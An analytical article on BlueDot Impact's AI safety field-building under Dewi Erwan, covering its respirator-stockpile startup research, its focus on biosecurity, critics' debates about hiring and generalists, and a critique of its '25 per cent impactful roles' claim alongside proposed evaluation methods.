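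Erwan also mentors people individually through MATS. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, Erwan offers to help fellows start a company in AI safety or security, or an ambitious field-building project. A founder would begin with possible scenarios, choose one threat, look for a response that suited their skills, and then plan how to hire a team and raise money. A field-builder might try to persuade a particular group to commit to AI safety. Erwan's examples are elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads and product managers at fast-growing start-ups. According to MATS's *Founding and field building*, fellows get at least two half-hour meetings a week.

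Erwan is looking for people who are "intense", work very hard and have "a burning desire to make AI go well". Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, shares his interest in founders. In BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, Kidd told Erwan that the field badly needs "amplifiers", people who can connect technical work with operations and strategy. Kidd knows the field well, but MATS and BlueDot both exist to bring people into it, so their agreement is only modest evidence of that need.

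### The search for someone to stockpile respirators

The startup studio reversed the order of Incubator Week. BlueDot would study a problem before looking for a founder. It had noticed that its existing approach worked well for people who already had expertise and a project in mind. Fifteen founders who had each raised at least $1 million had joined the AGI Strategy course, and BlueDot wanted to learn how to direct such people towards problems it considered urgent.

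BlueDot chose stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic as its first problem. It asked readers to imagine that an attacker releases ten pathogens at once. Each spreads about as easily as the virus that causes COVID-19 and kills 20 per cent of those it infects. Governments order people to stay at home, which works only while homes have food, water and energy. If the workers who supply these expect to catch a disease and fatally infect their families, they will stop going to work. Cold and hungry people will then leave home and infect one another.

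BlueDot estimated that the United States had enough disposable N95 masks to protect its healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for critical workers in other industries. It also thought these masks would not protect people well enough in this scenario. It favoured reusable rubber-like respirators, which have filters that last six to twelve months and cost less over a long emergency.

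BlueDot wrote that perhaps 30 per cent of the population or more would die if the attack happened today, but it put a question mark after the figure and showed no calculation. If each person caught only one disease, at most 20 per cent would die, so a toll of 30 per cent requires many people to catch more than one, or to die from the collapse of supplies. The argument for a stockpile does not depend on there being ten pathogens, since a single disease that killed a fifth of those infected could easily keep workers at home. The assumption that they would come back if they had good respirators is weaker, because they would also have to trust the equipment and leave their families each day.

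BlueDot spent three weeks on the subject and interviewed more than 50 experts. It then organised its plan around three questions:

- **What needs doing?** Someone had to design respirators that fit many kinds of face, make them cheaply in large numbers, and prepare to distribute them quickly.
- **Who will pay?** BlueDot thought philanthropists were most likely to, though a company might also sell pandemic insurance to critical industries. It put the cost for North America at $1 billion to $20 billion.
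- **Who will do it?** BlueDot wanted serial entrepreneurs with experience of design, engineering and manufacturing.

BlueDot preferred entrepreneurs with a record of success to the junior talent that other AI safety incubators recruit, because it considered past success the best predictor of future success. It knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on the problem, so one capable founder could have made a large difference. But recruiting entrepreneurs made the question of funding harder. They are used to finding customers, and here the most likely customer was a philanthropist who had not yet agreed to pay. BlueDot's standard pitch to founders was supposed to include either a proven business model or more than $100 million in philanthropy, and for respirators it was still looking for both.

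BlueDot has not since reported finding a founder or starting a company for respirators, but it has developed its research method further. BlueDot Impact's *A playbook for field strategy* recommends making 50 calls in the first 50 days and writing a draft that experts can criticise as it grows. It also warns against moving from a goal to a plan without asking what has stopped people from reaching the goal. BlueDot has used the method to draft strategies for disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting pandemics early. Incubator Week does not require participants to have founded anything before. BlueDot may have found serial entrepreneurs too hard to recruit, but it has not published an assessment of the experiment.

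### Why biosecurity stayed and alternative proteins went

BlueDot Impact is an AI safety organisation, but it also went looking for a manufacturer of respirators. Its subject was wider than AI when the founders announced it in 2022. It said then that it wanted more people working on "some of the world's most pressing problems", and its team had already run a course on alternative proteins.

BlueDot has since dropped the protein course from its accounts of its own history. The brief history in its 2025 course plan begins with AI alignment and goes on to governance and biosecurity, and the timeline on its *About us* page is similar. Neither mentions alternative proteins or explains why BlueDot stopped teaching them. The most likely reason is that protecting humanity from advanced AI had become the purpose of most of BlueDot's work and of its largest known grant. Better substitutes for meat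 may do a great deal of good, but they do little to serve that purpose.

BlueDot kept biosecurity when it narrowed its focus because it had come to treat it as part of the defence against AI. In *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Ang discusses three main threats, one of which is bioterrorism. In its post, the startup studio called bioweapons one of the earliest and most tangible ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe.

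*Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument on BlueDot's blog. Biological engineering is getting cheaper while AI models get better at biology, so more people may become able to make a pathogen far more dangerous than a natural one. The cost of synthesising a pathogen has fallen below $100,000, and AI models outperform experts in tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Defences improve more slowly because they depend on physical equipment, while AI assistance can spread as fast as software.

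The evidence for cheaper engineering comes from Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA. They were experts, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Tests of AI models provide some of the missing evidence, because beginners' experiments often fail for lack of experienced help, which a model might provide. Still, solving a laboratory problem in a test is much easier than making, growing and releasing a weapon.

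The change in justification has had less effect on what BlueDot teaches. In the syllabus of its *Biosecurity* course, the part on AI takes an hour and ten minutes, half as long as the overview of how to detect infections early. Participants can also choose to study protective equipment, and most of the course would be just as useful against a natural pandemic.

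## What critics dispute and what the evidence shows

BlueDot turned to grants and founders because existing organisations cannot hire everyone it trains. Some critics doubt that the field is short of newcomers at all. Others object to the kind of people the training favours or to BlueDot's dominance. An evaluation specialist has asked whether anyone knows that the courses work.

### Can the field absorb the people it attracts?

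People who want to do research after an introductory course usually apply for a fellowship, in which they work under an experienced researcher for a few months. More than 20 fellowships now exist, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a review of hiring by Weronika Żurek, who still expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. Erwan estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 people work full-time in AI safety. Some people do several fellowships, so there are fewer new researchers than graduates, but employing even half of the graduates would expand the field by at least a third in a year.

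In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what was holding back hiring. The main problem for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to hire more people look for recruits who need almost no supervision. AI is making it harder for beginners to get hired. Experienced engineers notice badly designed code written by AI, while junior ones often accept it, and employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. MATS's own business is training junior researchers, so it had little to gain from reporting that the field struggles to employ them.

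BlueDot heard much the same from employers. For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, it spoke to more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people able to lead work independently from the start. BlueDot concluded that capable outsiders mostly lack context, which its AGI Strategy course can provide. That is plausible for an engineer or a civil servant with ten years' experience, but a recent graduate also lacks that experience, which a 25-hour course can't replace.

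Slow and cautious hiring may be part of the problem too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager elsewhere routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stay open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of these accounts come from people still trying to enter the field, and employers have complaints too. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when given real work.

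Erwan answers that the field needs many more teams working on different problems, which fits BlueDot Impact's advice that newcomers look for a problem before a job. New organisations create jobs, but they also need managers and money, and by one estimate only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. Founders who have already run a company ease the shortage of managers, while those straight out of a course probably add to it.

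Nobody has published the figures that would settle the matter, such as how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail. The interviews suggest that the field could use many more experienced people but cannot employ beginners as fast as courses and fellowships produce them.

### Too many researchers, too few organisers

When critics began to press this point in August 2025, only three of the 20-odd full-time fellowships were for people who did not want to do research, and none accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. By spring 2026 there were about seven such programmes, with some 300 places between them.

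One critic argued that this wastes talent. Someone better at research than 94 per cent of people may fail to win a research fellowship, but might have been better than 99 per cent at advocacy or government work. Those who do win fellowships often end up running organisations or talking to politicians, work that uses their second-best skill. Newcomers also see that the programmes focus on research and conclude that it is the only way into the field.

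This critic thanked Erwan and 23 others for sharing their thoughts, which does not mean that Erwan agreed. But BlueDot Impact has since taken a similar position in its event notice on generalists, and Erwan's mentoring at MATS is not for researchers either. In BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* (2025), Erwan interviewed Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, who has a politics degree and became an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind. Kachra received 700 job rejections along the way, so the episode also shows how hard it is to enter the field. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also says that people neglect operations and management because such work seems less exciting.

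The evidence for a shortage of generalists is weaker than this agreement suggests. Organisations that were launching a residency for generalists made the claim that non-research vacancies attract only a few suitable applicants, based on their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior people. Critics also cite a survey in which 25 leaders ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit, but the survey covered effective altruism as a whole.

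There is also a case for favouring researchers. The August 2025 critic imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One was a researcher who had risen to manage other researchers, and the other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company and had discovered AI safety in mid-career. The critic thought employers would be wrong to favour the researcher. An experienced hiring manager replied that, with nothing else to go on, the researcher was the better choice, because a researcher can learn to manage people, while the other candidate could not learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having tried to teach mathematics to non-technical staff and seen all of them drop out.

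People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Someone who decides which research to fund needs technical judgement, unlike an accountant. Between them are programme managers and chiefs of staff, who may need to know the field well without being able to do its research. These are the jobs BlueDot's general course could most plausibly help people get.

BlueDot's course format also suits mid-career people better than a fellowship does. Few people with a family and a mortgage will leave a good job for three months on lower pay with nothing certain afterwards, but they can study for a few hours a week. One proposal is to approach such people directly instead of waiting for them to apply. In 2026, organisers used tournament results to pick the best competitive debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks on AI risk and then helped those who were interested apply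 for positions. Supporters want to do the same with other professions and to use BlueDot's career transition grants for those who decide to move. A sceptical reader replied that a difficult transition usefully selects for commitment. BlueDot has also tried a shorter format. In September 2026 it described Context Week, a four-day experiment in helping people understand the field and decide how to contribute.

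The complaint applies more to the fellowships than to BlueDot, which accepts people from any profession. But BlueDot is the usual first step on the research route, and it does not publish a breakdown of the jobs its graduates take. It may be teaching lawyers and managers who find the next step open mainly to programmers.

### "Just send people to BlueDot"

People who want to start a local AI safety course often hear that they should send students to BlueDot instead. Some of this advice comes from grantmakers, which makes it hard to ignore.

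Local organisers reply that BlueDot turns away many people worth teaching. In March 2025 it was accepting 47 per cent of applicants to its governance course and 28 per cent to its alignment course. A staff member acknowledged meeting rejected applicants who seemed very promising. Many had written poor applications, and some got in on their third or fourth attempt. Erwan had noticed the same weakness in 2021, and it persisted despite four years of growth. A Hungarian group found that its own online course attracted motivated people from around the world who had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected.

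Running a group also trains the person who runs it. Several organisations in the field, including BlueDot, began as local or national groups.

In a public reply in 2025, Erwan agreed with much of this and thought it a mistake to leave a problem alone because somebody else was working on it. He said that BlueDot had no real rival and would benefit from one, as Adidas had from Puma. The defenders of local groups do not want to replace BlueDot. They accept that most newcomers should still go there unless a competent group exists nearby, and that a 40-year-old professional may not take a student-run course seriously. Another objection to local groups is that alignment research is the same everywhere, so there is little reason to organise it by city. That is less true of governance, where people need to know a particular government and often have to live near it.

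Money may matter more than principle here. BlueDot has raised $71 million. A volunteer project that handles administration for local groups had taught about 400 people by 2025 for roughly the price of a Zoom subscription. That figure leaves out the value of the volunteers' labour, and nobody has compared what the two sets of students learned. But a funder could support many local groups for a small fraction of BlueDot's budget, though assessing them all would take time, which would be the main drawback.

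Some groups, such as AI Safety Montréal, now teach BlueDot's curriculum in person. This gives people another chance of a place on a course, but it doesn't reduce the field's dependence on one syllabus. Researchers also recommend BlueDot's reading list to beginners who never apply for the course, so its choice of topics influences many people besides its graduates. Erwan wants BlueDot to have a rival, which would do more to reduce this dependence if it chose different readings.

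A related worry is that the field is closed to outsiders. Some of its members believe that anyone able enough to contribute will discover AI safety unaided, so they discourage outreach. Employers sometimes judge candidates' commitment by which events and programmes they have attended, or by whether they use the community's vocabulary. According to MATS, a recommendation from someone the employer trusts is the most persuasive thing a candidate can have. All this favours people who already have friends in the field.

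Erwan has published no direct answer to the charge of insularity or elitism. Free online courses lower the first barrier to entering the field, and BlueDot has been especially keen to recruit experienced professionals from outside the community. But recruiting from the groups Erwan suggests approaching, such as olympiad mathematicians and elite soldiers, would make the field more varied but no less selective.

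### What does "25 per cent" mean?

BlueDot Impact says on its homepage that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Longterm Wiki's copy of the homepage shows that the claim had appeared by 20 March 2026.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in 2026 and found that BlueDot published no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. The homepage still had none of the three in November 2026. The denominator alone could change the result a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people take a course, 300 answer a survey, and 75 of those have found a role. That is 25 per cent of respondents, but 7.5 per cent of the people who took the course.

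If the figure covers all graduates, it is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, but in late 2025 BlueDot thought that only about 2,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety. The newest graduates have not had six months to find a job, so this comparison is slightly unfair. But BlueDot already had more than 6,000 alumni in March 2026, and a quarter of 6,000 is 1,500, which would be between half and three quarters of the current workforce as Erwan estimates it.

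BlueDot has described its results in several ways:

| When | People taught | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 342 offered places in 2022 | 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | Around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" |
| March 2026 | Over 6,000 | 25 per cent in "impactful roles" within six months |
| November 2026 | Over 10,000 | The same 25 per cent; elsewhere, "100s" working on making AI go well |

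The 2025 figure comes from job adverts, including BlueDot Impact's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*. It counts graduates who held such jobs at the time, some of whom may have had them before taking a course. The "100s" figure is on the technical course's page and refers to all BlueDot Impact graduates since 2022. Hundreds and 1,500 can both be right only if "impactful roles" covers much more than AI safety. The term may include biosecurity, ordinary jobs at AI companies and in government, or short fellowships.

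In another advert, BlueDot Impact said it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025. At a placement rate of 25 per cent, that would have required 4,000 new graduates, but BlueDot's published total of graduates rose only from about 5,000 in that advert to over 6,000 in March 2026. It could also have placed earlier graduates, but it has not reported whether it met the target.

### Erwan's evaluation of the 2022 course

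BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, an evaluation that Erwan published in May 2024, provides better evidence. The course had 450 applicants and offered places to 342. Erwan's team judged from the application forms that 18 of these already worked on AI safety. Two years later, the team searched for all 342 online, sent out a survey and counted 123 who worked on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36 per cent, though BlueDot gives the figure as 37.

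Erwan credited the course with only part of the increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied, and Erwan argued the course had helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had other plans or none. Erwan thought most of them would not have entered the field without the course, although the evaluation's conclusion counts all 20.

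This is far more informative than the 25 per cent. It has a date, a denominator and a fairly clear outcome, and it separates people who were already heading for such careers from those who were not. It also suggests that the course was cheap. The course cost about £150,000, at about £440 a student, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If only 11 owed their careers to it, the cost was still under £14,000 each, well below BlueDot's average career transition grant of about $63,000.

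The weak point is the judgement about what people would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and interest in AI risk grew quickly over the two years that Erwan studied. Someone who had no plans to work on AI safety in January 2022 might well have taken it up by 2024 without any course. The judgement could also be wrong in the other direction, since some of the 85 might have given up if nobody had taught them.

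Readers also objected to the original title because it described the graduates as "having an impact" when Erwan had counted only what they worked on. He changed the wording. The phrase "impactful roles" on the homepage is open to the same objection.

### How to find out

People who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested in it, and BlueDot picks those it thinks most promising, so many would do well without the course. This selection effect can be strong. At MATS, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined often find their own way into a field. Bernardi concluded in 2024 that course organisers could never know which of their graduates' later steps were due to the course.

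A rough comparison was possible, because Erwan's team could have looked up the 108 people BlueDot rejected in 2022 online, as it did the 342. If 5 per cent of the rejected applicants had entered the field, the course would look much better than if 30 per cent had. The comparison would still overstate the course's effect, because they were presumably weaker applicants.

Thomas-Walters proposes reducing this problem with a method called regression discontinuity. A programme scores its applicants and accepts everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it are nearly alike, because the scores aren't precise enough to separate them reliably. The evaluator checks who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. If the share doing so jumps at the cutoff, the programme probably caused the jump. Organisers already have the scores, and much of the other data they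 need is on LinkedIn, though they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using it all.

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published results for this or any other comparison group. Most are too small to run such a study alone. If 10 per cent of narrowly rejected applicants and 15 per cent of narrowly accepted ones entered the field, an evaluator would need about 700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. LASR Labs, which trains technical researchers, takes 12 to 16 people at a time. BlueDot teaches thousands a year, so it is one of the few organisations that could run the study alone.

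The study would have limits. Some rejected applicants get into BlueDot later, and anyone can read much of the syllabus without a place, so it would measure the benefit of a place rather than the value of the material. It would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants, whereas an organiser at ML4Good, which runs training camps, thinks the best three people in a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help.

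Even a good result would not show whether the field had gained a worker. If a graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the course has changed who does the work but not how much of it gets done. To check, somebody would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. BlueDot may often add little where research vacancies attract dozens of qualified people, but its effect could be much larger for operations jobs that employers struggle to fill. Courses can also help by bringing people into the field sooner or by saving employers some of the work of sifting applicants.

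Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would give even stronger evidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS resists the idea for his own programme because AGI may be only a few years away and volunteer mentors want to choose the best fellows. BlueDot has less reason to object, because its groups do not depend on a mentor picking each member and it has already used random selection to test its advice on projects.

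Kidd reports that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees. If so, an unpublished investigation of BlueDot may exist and could help explain why the funder committed over $25 million in 2025, but outsiders cannot check it while it stays private. Kidd thinks the funder's specialists may judge such programmes better than an outside evaluator would, because the work is so technical. Other readers of the audit replied that knowing about AI safety does not make someone good at measuring impact.

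The audit soon prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good also said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next intake. Erwan has not published a response to the audit.
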